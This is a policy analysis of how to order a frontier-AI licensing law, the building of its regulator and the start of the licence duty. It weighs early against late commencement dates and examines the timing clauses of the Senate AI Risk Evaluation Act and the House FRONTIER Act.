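# Starting an AI licensing regime: the order of law, regulator and licence duty

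## What must exist before a licence can be required

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license banks, airlines, medicines and nuclear reactors. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and at least one leading AI company have proposed licensing frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Bills often define these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and 10^26 is a common threshold. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models. The central rule of any licensing law is the licence duty, which forbids anyone to carry on the activity without a licence.

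A company can comply with a licence requirement only if a regulator is able to issue the licence. For frontier AI, such regulators mostly do not exist yet. A government that wants a licensing regime therefore has to pass a law, build a regulator and bring the licence duty into force. The order and timing of these steps determine whether companies can comply, have to shut down, or continue operating without oversight.

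### Licences and their alternatives

Registration is the least demanding alternative to licensing. A company tells an authority who it is and what it does, and the authority can refuse to register it only if the form is incomplete. Disclosure also requires a company to publish or report facts about its models. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure, with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports at their core, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under liability, a company decides for itself how to act, and pays damages if harm follows and a court holds it responsible.

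The usual argument for requiring a licence is that if a model could do very severe harm, a rule that applies only after the harm comes too late. Smith (2024) makes this argument in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, a survey of the legal options published on the website Lawfare. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, had made a similar point about supervisors who can only penalise a company after the fact. It also limited licensing to the highest-risk activities, and warned that requiring licences for the models of its day might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Those models are now more than three years old, so the warning is weak evidence about current ones, but its underlying test, whether the risk is large enough to justify a licence, still seems right.

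There is also an intermediate option, a government power to block models. This lets a developer release a model unless an official objects, whereas a licence duty requires official approval before release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026 that includes independent safety testing and government authority to stop unsafe models.

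What happens when a regulator does not act matters most on the first day. Companies can register with an authority that has little more than an address, and the courts that hear liability claims are already open. But if the authority has no staff in post, a blocking power lets every model through, while a licence requirement means that no model can get through lawfully, however safe it is.

### What a law could license

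Smith divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling a large cluster of specialised chips, training the model, and releasing it. A law could require a licence at any of them. In his example of Microsoft and OpenAI, then close partners, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. He argues against licensing only the release, partly because a rival country could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before anyone had applied to release it. *Frontier AI Regulation* likewise says release licences may be inadequate on their own, although they most closely match licensing in other industries.

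*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, sets compute thresholds for a similar scheme. It would require a training licence for runs above 10^25 operations, a compute licence for data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations per second, and an application licence for developers who build products on a licensed model. A data centre at the compute threshold would need a little over three years to reach the training threshold, so the compute licence would cover sites far smaller than a frontier developer would choose for training.

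The remaining option is to define the law's scope by company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a statute should cover large developers, which it could identify by their annual spending on AI research and development, rather than depend entirely on the compute used for a particular model. One of their main examples is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Their proposal concerns whom a law covers and leaves open how strict the rules should be, so a government could combine it with a licence.

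The number of applications the regulator receives at the start also depends on what the law licenses. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten firms at the US frontier, so a company licence would bring about ten applications. If ten firms each released four covered models a year, a release licence would bring forty a year. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want a fresh review whenever a developer deploys an updated version, so on their view the regulator could not approve later releases automatically. ControlAI's application licence would cover many more businesses. Its proposal offers automatic approval for submissions that closely resemble existing licences, but this would not reduce the initial workload because no licences would exist yet.

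### The licensing machinery

The licensing machinery is everything a government needs to decide an application. It begins with the legal powers to grant, refuse and revoke licences, attach conditions to them, and carry out inspections. A regulator without these powers can only put pressure on companies. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes the US government's review of new models in mid-2026 in roughly those terms, as a process with no published criteria, no defined timelines and no legal basis beyond pressure.

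A regulator can make little use of its powers without staff who understand the models. Smith observed that machine-learning expertise is concentrated in industry and universities and scarce in the federal government. He thought contractors could fill the gap for a while, but that the regulator would eventually need its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan still saw a shortage of technical expertise in government eighteen months later. A regulator with too few staff falls behind on applications or approves them without checking the company's claims.

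The regulator also needs money, some of it for computing power to run its own tests. ControlAI suggests charging the regulated companies fees, as the US Food and Drug Administration does. Fees can support a regulator once it is running, but it has to hire staff and write standards before the first applicant pays. Another budget must cover those months unless the law lets the regulator charge companies before they apply.

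A licensing regime also needs published standards that state what an applicant must show. Without them, companies cannot prepare, refusals look arbitrary and the public learns very little from an approval. Some of the content can stay secret. De Mooy points to export controls, where the US government has long published simple thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Settling the tests is harder, and nobody has done it yet. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy, and in November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues noted that the criteria for independent assessment were still neither fully established nor consistent between state and federal levels.

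Governments seem to have found it easier to set up institutions than to develop tests for AI systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rated 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in the area covered by an indicator that includes control over deployment. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because public documents may not cover everything a government does.

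Many proposals hand the testing to independent assessors, private bodies that a government accredits to check developers on its behalf. These assessors are also in short supply. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets such bodies earn an official designation, with a target date of 2028, but it doesn't require developers to use them. Connecticut has a pilot for up to five. Kalkar and colleagues describe the surrounding standards bodies, accreditors and adjudicators as nascent. Demand is arriving before supply. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that companies in its voluntary AI accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If a licence depends on an assessor's report and no accredited assessor exists, the regulator must either wait or accept a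 report from whomever the company picked.

The last requirements are easy to forget: an application form, a secure way to submit confidential material, a deadline for the regulator's decision, and an appeal body. Without a deadline, officials can refuse an application by never answering it. A refusal could close a line of business worth billions, and a company with no appeal body will go to the ordinary courts, which may know nothing about the subject and may suspend the decision while they learn about it.

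A regulator can take longer to build than any one of these parts because they depend on one another. An accreditor cannot approve assessors until it knows which standards they will apply. Assessors cannot report until developers give them access, and officials who rely on those reports cannot decide until they receive them. A delay in the standards therefore delays the accreditation, reports and decisions that follow.

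### Four dates that are easy to confuse

A bill becomes law on enactment, but the law may not require companies to do anything for some time. A duty in the law becomes binding on its commencement date. The regulator may start accepting applications on a third date and gain the power to impose penalties on a fourth. In a simple law all four dates can coincide, which is probably why people confuse them.

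In frontier AI, there is already a gap between when a law is enacted and when its duties begin. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, but the yearly independent audits it requires of large developers start in 2028, about a year and a half later. One law can also have several commencement dates. Three members of the US House of Representatives have published a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. That power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take effect after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

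A regulator can also open a web portal for applications long before it has standards for deciding them. The period that matters to companies is the start-up gap, which runs from enactment to the day the regulator can decide applications. Setting a later date for penalties does not close this gap. A company that operates without a licence before that date is still breaking the law, even though it goes unpunished, and its insurers and customers may care about that.

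### Two ways to get the order wrong

In this invented example, a country passes a licensing law in month 0. Its regulator opens for applications in month 15 and can start deciding them in month 18. One company has a model in public use and is training a successor, which it plans to release in month 24. The two columns differ only in when the licence duty and the penalties begin.

| Event | Duty too early | Duty too late |
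|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Licence duty begins | Month 6 | Month 36 |
| Penalties begin | Month 12 | Month 36 |
| Regulator accepts applications | Month 15 | Month 15 |
| Regulator can decide applications | Month 18 | Month 18 |

If the duty starts early, the company needs a licence from month 6, but nobody can issue one until month 18. For that year it can either switch off its model and stop training, or break the law and hope that officials don't enforce it. From month 12 officials can fine it for not having a licence, even though it still can't get one. If they don't enforce the law, the country in effect has no rule, and the companies most willing to take legal risks gain an advantage over cautious ones.

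If the licence duty starts late, nobody breaks the law, but the company operates without a licence for three years. It releases the successor in month 24 without asking anyone, although the regulator has been able to judge it since month 18.

Starting the duty in month 15, because the regulator is nominally open, would still require the company to hold a licence three months before it could get one. Month 18 is the earliest workable date, and only if the company has applied in good time and received a decision. That date avoids an impossible duty, but separate rules are still needed for the 18-month start-up gap, when nobody is supervised under the licensing law.

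Current US proposals include both patterns. Senator Bernie Sanders wants companies to suspend advanced AI development until regulators have set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. His proposal deliberately puts the prohibition before the regulatory system, because stopping development is the aim. The SAFE AI Act leans towards putting the system first, and Hashim and colleagues call its 18-month wait the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

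### Who wants licensing, and the law in December 2026

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an approval regime, lists several prominent supporters of licensing from 2023. In testimony to the US Senate, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed licensing requirements with risk assessments before release. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told senators that the country needed a licensing regime, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included one in their bipartisan framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts how the political mood then turned against regulation and the federal government opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

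Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. It relies on independent assessors for testing, so it would need a working regulator and a supply of assessors before the first licence could be issued. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Its sponsors promise due process as well as emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

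The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July that its sponsor has since revised, stays closer to disclosure. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that developers would publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. The July version used both training compute and company finances to decide whom to cover. Any company training a model above 10^26 operations counted as a frontier developer, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Heavier duties fell on those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena's outlet that disclosure and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates.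 Licensing does not yet have support from both groups.

No federal statute requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, although Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the government's unpublished 2026 arrangement for reviewing new models a de facto licensing system. President Trump has encouraged self-policing, and the accord that leading AI companies signed with him in September is voluntary. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Several bills were already circulating on 4 December, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus about which of their main ideas could make it into a final law.

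## Weighing an early start against a late one

A licence duty that begins before the regulator can decide applications is unworkable, but a legislature has some influence over when the regulator is ready. It can accept rough standards and a small staff so that the regulator opens within about six months, or it can wait two or three years for tested methods and accredited assessors. A quick start probably makes the early licensing decisions worse, while a slow one lets companies release more models that no licensing official has reviewed.

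### What a long gap lets through

Some models released during the start-up gap may never get a review. If the duty covers only new releases, those models can stay on sale indefinitely. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training.

The best reply is that frontier models go out of date fast. Dean Ball, one of the two proponents of defining the law's scope by company, wrote in June 2026 that developers recover a significant share of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Customers would therefore soon move from unlicensed models to successors that need a licence. This argument is fair for models that a company runs on its own servers. It is much weaker for published weights, and a model that can assist a serious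 cyberattack can still do so after a better one comes out.

A simple formula gives a first idea of the scale:

releases in the gap = release rate × length of the gap

On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). At that rate, the company would release about 30 models (4 ÷ 7 × 52) during a 12-month gap without licensing decisions.

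Thirty a year is probably too high even as a count of releases. The seven weeks seem to start with the launch of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and end with another release, so they contain three intervals, which gives a rate of about 22 a year. Google was also slower earlier in 2026. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) covers a period when the company released models from its faster, cheaper Flash line at about 14 a year, while its promised flagship was months late.

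There are far fewer real jumps in capability. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index for comparing models, one point above Google's previous best, and mainly offered lower cost and higher speed. Argon was a bigger step, scoring 53 against 30 for Google's last model above the Flash class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). More than seven months separated the two. At that rate, a 12-month gap would contain about two such models.

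| What one counts, for Google alone | 6-month gap | 12-month gap | 18-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases, at the autumn 2026 rate | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Flash releases, at the earlier 2026 rate | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Models above the Flash class, one every seven months | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom row understates what a regulator would miss, because small steps add up. Google's best Flash model had reached 41 by the time Argon came out, so almost half of the rise from 30 to 53 had already happened in the cheaper line. The formula also leaves out models that companies keep for their own use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. A duty that covered only releases would not reach those models, whenever it started.

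### How far capability moves in the meantime

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reports. An 18-month gap would then bring about as much progress as three years at the old pace, or between about two and four and a half years' worth across METR's range. The regulator might draft its tests for the models on sale at enactment and then have to apply them to very different ones.

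Supporters of a late start can reply that this evidence comes from a single company and from scores on well-specified tests. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Outsiders therefore cannot check the doubling, and a legislature should not pick a date as though that figure were exact. Still, even at the bottom of METR's range, models change faster during the gap than they used to.

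A distant date also gives companies time to lobby for a later one. The government may change before the date arrives, and the EU has already postponed parts of its AI Act. But a near date that the regulator plainly cannot meet gives companies a much better argument for delay. Some companies may not want a delay. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Supporting a slower pace did not commit them to a particular date for a licence duty, and their support may weaken once a bill sets one.

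### What goes wrong in a hurry

The first argument for a late start is that a regulator needs standards before it takes applications. The US government's informal review of new models in mid-2026 had none. That June the administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model at the time, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), even the officials in charge did not seem to know what a company had to do to get approval. Applicants would be in much the same position if a regulator opened under a new statute before it had any standards.

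But waiting may not produce the standards, since almost three years of work on AI evaluation have not settled them. Officials might learn more from deciding ten applications than from another year of drafting. The June restrictions also weaken the case for delay, because they came without any licensing law. If a model frightens officials during the start-up gap, they will probably use whatever powers they have, and companies will face improvised approvals anyway.

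A rushed regulator can approve a dangerous model, which customers may then trust more than they would have trusted an unreviewed one. It can also delay every applicant. Ball's account suggests that delay is very expensive, because each lost week comes out of the few months when a model earns most. If that period lasts 16 weeks, an eight-week backlog would take up half of it.

The size of that loss depends on competitors, though. If all frontier developers wait equally long, a model's best months start later but need not be fewer. The model loses some of those months if a rival outside the law's reach releases something comparable during the wait, or if the regulator clears a competing model much earlier. An inexperienced regulator could easily clear applicants that far apart, so the order in which it handles its first applications matters almost as much as its speed.

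Hurried rules may also favour the largest companies, though no study seems to have tested this for frontier AI. A company with a big legal department and its own evaluation team can respond to vague requirements in weeks, which a newcomer can't do. However, there are so few firms at the US frontier that a narrowly drawn duty would cover hardly any small companies on the first day. It would mainly hurt a firm about to reach the frontier. A late start also hurts that firm if it reaches the frontier just as the duty begins, because the established developers will have been able to earn money without a licence until then.

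Some critics worry more about how a licensing regime would develop than about its first year. Ball told 80,000 Hours that his big concern about attempts to control AI was that they could lock society into a bad arrangement. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) gives China as an example of how such arrangements grow. China made internet platforms register their algorithms from 2022, and a year later it required security assessments and registration for public generative AI services. On Loesel's account, regulators then began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel would rather keep voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already evaluates models before release.

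The fear that officials will use licences for political ends is an objection to government approval on any date. It is a weak argument for a late start, because the Chinese scheme began gently and became strict later. A legislature with this fear can list the permitted grounds for refusal in the statute, and that protection works equally well in month 6 and month 36.

### How forecasts change the choice

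How harmful a long gap would be depends heavily on how soon much more capable AI arrives. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because of METR's findings. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

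Their forecasts put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method. If Congress enacted a licensing law in January 2027 and the regulator needed 18 months to start work, the regulator would make its first decisions in July 2028, after almost all of those dates.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the November update, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed amount of computing power, so that each improvement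 speeds up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence so far does not justify much confidence that this loop would run for long.

A rough calculation shows what this disagreement means for the date. Let p be the chance that very dangerous models arrive during the gap, H the harm that a hurried regulator would prevent if they did, and C the cost of hurrying, including wrong refusals and badly drafted rules. Hurrying is worthwhile if

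p × H > C

H has to be more than twice C if p is 50%, and more than five times C if p is 20%. The severe harms discussed in this debate are large enough that both conditions could easily hold, in which case Erdil and Kokotajlo should want a similar date. They did agree on more than Patel had expected, including that society needs a workable plan on either forecast.

H is harder to estimate, however. A regulator with no working tests would prevent almost nothing, and then even a high p does not justify an early duty. Forecasts of short timelines are therefore a better reason to fund the regulator's rapid development than to write an early date into the law and hope the regulator is ready by then. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

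Forecasts also change faster than legislation. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A bill can easily spend longer than that in committee. In August, the same group's most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's findings in November. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. Starting in 2029 fails the first test, but a bungled start in 2027 might discredit licensing for the years in which Erdil expects it to matter.

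### The rush before a deadline

The release rate in the formula may rise once a start date is public, because companies can avoid the cost of a licence and the risk of refusal by acting before that date.

American landowners have done something similar with endangered species. The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in old pine forest, and the Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to kill the bird or damage its habitat. Once woodpeckers settle on private land, the owner may lose the right to cut the timber. Owners can avoid this restriction by cutting their pines before the trees are old enough to attract the birds.

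Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners in North Carolina did this. They used data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots to examine how likely owners were to harvest a plot and how old the trees were when they did. They also used a 1997–98 survey of over 400 landowners, described by the Cato Institute (2003), a libertarian think tank. Owners harvested more and cut younger timber where the risk of woodpeckers was higher. The Cato Institute's *Anti-Conservation Incentives* puts the cost to an owner at up to $200,000 per woodpecker colony. The effect on harvesting may not have lasted, since evidence from the 1990s is more mixed.

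*Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004) found that landowners near known or perceived woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and more likely to clear the whole stand when they did. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998), an earlier paper by one of the two North Carolina researchers, found this response among industrial landowners but not other private owners.

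These owners were reacting to the risk that a rule would one day reach them, rather than to a date in a statute. A published map of protected habitat is closer to an announced deadline, because it shows owners which land the rules are likely to cover. In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) estimated that owners developed land roughly one year earlier than they otherwise would have, and found that habitat land lost value when the map came out. They called their results quite preliminary.

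Frontier developers resemble the industrial landowners more than the small ones, because they are large, have good legal advice and would know exactly what a licence might cost them. Zhang's result on perceived habitat also suggests that a rush could begin while a bill is still in committee. But the size of the effect does not carry over, because an owner can fell trees within days of hearing about a rule, while a training run takes months and many chips. Frontier developers are also already racing one another, and a company that releases four models in seven weeks may have few releases left to bring forward.

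The rewards also differ, because felling the pines keeps the restriction away for decades, while an early release does so only if the law exempts existing models. Otherwise, the developer gains only the time until the duty begins. That time could still be valuable if Ball is right that much of a model's revenue comes in its first few months.

The length of the gap limits what companies can do with it. In three months, a developer can release nearly finished models early, perhaps by cutting safety tests short. Eighteen months is probably enough to plan and complete new training runs. Near the end of the gap, a developer might open an unfinished model to a few customers and then argue that it was already on the market when the duty began. Google similarly gave Argon only to selected users at first.

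## Writing the clause that starts the licence duty

The commencement clause is the sentence in a statute that sets when a duty begins. If a US federal statute has no such clause, its duties normally bind from the day of enactment, a default the Supreme Court restated in *Gozlon-Peretz v. United States* (1991). The day of enactment is the least workable start date for a licence duty.

### Five ways to set the date

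Suppose a regulator plans to decide its first applications in month 18 but falls nine months behind. The table shows how each kind of clause would then affect a company that already operates frontier models. It leaves out the time the regulator spends on each application.

| Clause | Duty begins | Months when the company needs a licence but cannot get one | Months of lawful operation before the duty |
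|---|---|---|---|
| On enactment | Month 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Fixed later date | Month 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Certified readiness | Month 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Staged: largest companies | Month 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Staged: other companies | Month 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed date with a fallback | Month 18 | 0 (the fallback covers 9) | 18 |

If the licence duty starts on enactment, developers bear all the harm from any delay in opening the licensing office. The duty is also easy to abuse, because every company is in breach until the office opens and officials can pick which ones to fine. A government hostile to the industry could turn the duty into a ban by never opening the office.

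With a fixed later date, developers know when to be ready, and they are worse off only if the regulator is late. If the regulator is ready early, the public is worse off, since companies can operate unlicensed until the date. Companies that want more time can try to make the regulator miss the date by suing over the draft standards or lobbying against its budget.

Under a readiness clause, the licence duty begins when an official certifies that the regulator can decide applications. This spares companies from needing a licence that the regulator cannot yet issue, but it leaves the public without the duty's protection during any delay. The official also has something close to a veto over the law, because the duty cannot start until the certificate is signed. An official under political pressure might also certify a regulator that is not ready. Legislators can limit both abuses by listing objective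 tests, such as published standards and a minimum number of accredited assessors, and by having someone outside the agency sign the certificate.

A legislature can get a similar effect by telling the regulator to create the duty by rule. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make companies keep the ability to shut down their AI systems, with rules due 90 days after enactment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have no duty until the department wrote the rules, so it could postpone the duty by not writing them.

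Staged dates reduce the regulator's first workload, but the first group of companies is hurt most by its mistakes, and the public remains exposed to risk from those in later groups. Companies can also arrange their business to stay in a later group. For example, the top size tier in the FRONTIER Act, the House disclosure bill, covers only developers with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer that spent $20 billion on a model and used it only in-house, with almost no sales, would fall outside that tier and the one below it. Staging by activity, with releases first and training later, leaves the same gap for models that companies keep in-house.

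With a fixed date and a fallback, everyone knows in advance what happens if the regulator is late. The statute might allow one postponement of limited length, or give interim permission to any company that has filed a complete application. Developers and the public then share the burden of delay, since developers have to apply and meet conditions and the public accepts some months of lighter supervision. Developers could abuse the fallback by filing thin applications, and a regulator could come to rely on it for years, so it needs a test of completeness and an end date. This seems the best of the five options for a licence duty, because it deals with a late regulator without outlawing companies or leaving them unregulated.

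### The Senate bill with no start date

U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, has no commencement clause. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would cover AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy.

Section 4 requires every developer of such a system to take part in the programme and to hand over what the Energy Secretary requests, which may include code, training data and model weights. It forbids anyone to deploy a covered system without meeting those obligations, and sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Section 5 gives the Secretary 90 days to establish the programme, which creates the same timing problem. The scheme is less strict than a full licence, since a developer has to take part in testing but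 doesn't have to pass.

Read literally, the ban on deployment begins on the day of enactment, when there is no programme to join. A developer that keeps its models on sale until the Secretary opens the programme on day 90 would owe at least

90 days × $1 million a day = $90 million

and every further day of government delay would add another million. Withdrawing the models might not help either. The fine also applies to a developer that fails to take part in the programme, whether or not it deploys anything, and the bill's definition of a developer includes a company that merely owns a covered system for use in commerce.

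A court would probably prefer another reading, which has a basis in the bill's definitions. Section 3 defines "program" as the one "established under section 5". Until the Secretary establishes it, developers have no programme to take part in, so none can breach the duty to take part and none is barred from deploying. Courts also avoid interpretations that demand the impossible, and they resolve serious doubt about a penal statute in the defendant's favour. This reading also fits the programme's stated purpose, to supply Congress with test data, better than a reading that shuts down the industry unannounced.

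The government could answer that the sponsors deliberately left a delay out of section 4, since they wrote one into section 5. That argument is reasonable but probably not strong enough, given what that reading would require of companies.

The more lenient reading turns section 4 into a readiness clause controlled by the Energy Secretary, who could delay the licence duty by missing the 90-day deadline. It also leaves open what counts as establishing a programme. If the Secretary signed an order on day 90 creating an office with no testers, the fines might start that day.

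A short amendment could make section 4 take effect 60 days after the Secretary publishes notice that the programme is accepting participants. If the Secretary has not published the notice within 180 days of enactment, developers could meet the duty by sending the Secretary a list of their covered systems and their own test results. The department could operate this fallback even if it had hired nobody to run tests, because it would need only a secure way to receive the documents.

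### The FRONTIER Act and the first assessor

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would license independent assessors rather than developers. The order of steps still matters, because the largest developers would have to hire an assessor that holds a licence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue those licences. These are the main dates in the text of July 2026:

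| Provision | Date | If the government is late |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on safety frameworks, assessor licences and model changes | 180 days after enactment | No stated consequence |
| Large developers publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor | One year after enactment | Duty still begins |
| Large developers file a disclosure statement and pay a fee | One year after enactment | Duty still begins, perhaps with no form to file |
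| Very large developers retain a licensed assessor | One year after the first licence for an assessor with spare capacity | Duty waits |
| Commerce Secretary may suspend a model in an emergency | Enactment | Not applicable |
| Federal law blocks certain state rules | Enactment | States stay blocked |

A company that grows into one of the size tiers later gets at least 90 days from the day it qualifies.

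The bill's predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), did contain an impossible duty. This discussion draft from June gave developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue one year from enactment to retain a licensed assessor, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It set no deadline for the rules under which assessors could get licences. It also allowed 60 days to set up the responsible agency and three more months to appoint a director, which would have left about seven months to write and consult on the rules, license the first assessors and let developers sign contracts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far, but argued that a government cannot realistically build the capacity for complex regulation in days or even months. The assessor scheme would also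 have expired three years after enactment, so every month of delay would have left it a month less to operate.

The July text fixes this by tying the duty to the first licence for an assessor "with capacity to accept an engagement". No developer can need an assessor before the government has licensed one. But licensing a single assessor starts a one-year period for every developer. If there are five very large developers and the only licensed assessor has room for one client, four of them will be in breach when the year ends, and together could face fines of up to $4 million a day. The period would continue even if that assessor lost its licence before the year ended.

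The bill takes some steps to prevent a shortage of assessors. Assessors may subcontract parts of their work to specialists, and they get broad immunity from lawsuits over disasters caused by the models they assess, which should make the business more attractive. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, must report every year on how many assessors hold licences and whether they can meet demand. But the duty still applies to a developer that looked for an assessor and couldn't find one. The simplest fix would be to suspend the duty for any developer that can prove it tried, as long as the Comptroller General's latest report shows a shortage.

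The opposite danger is that the duty never begins, because it starts only after an assessor has been licensed. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for deciding an assessor's application. If the first licence came six months after the rules, the duty would start about two years after enactment. States could not apply their own rules in the meantime, because another clause blocks them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets of that clause. The Illinois audits due in 2028 could therefore be blocked before any federally licensed assessor had started work.

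Large developers would still face some outside scrutiny. From one year after enactment, each would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer but needs no licence, so this duty doesn't depend on the Under Secretary. Developers could also write their frameworks from the statute alone if the detailed rules were late, because the bill lists what a framework must contain.

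The disclosure statement requirement is more vulnerable to delay. One year after enactment, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current statement on file and has paid the fee. The Under Secretary has to prescribe the form and set the fee, but the bill sets no deadline for either. If the form isn't ready in time, developers could face penalties of $10,000 a day for not filing it. The bill makes the same mistake as the Senate bill, although the penalty is one hundredth of the Senate bill's minimum and a form is easy to produce.

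Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

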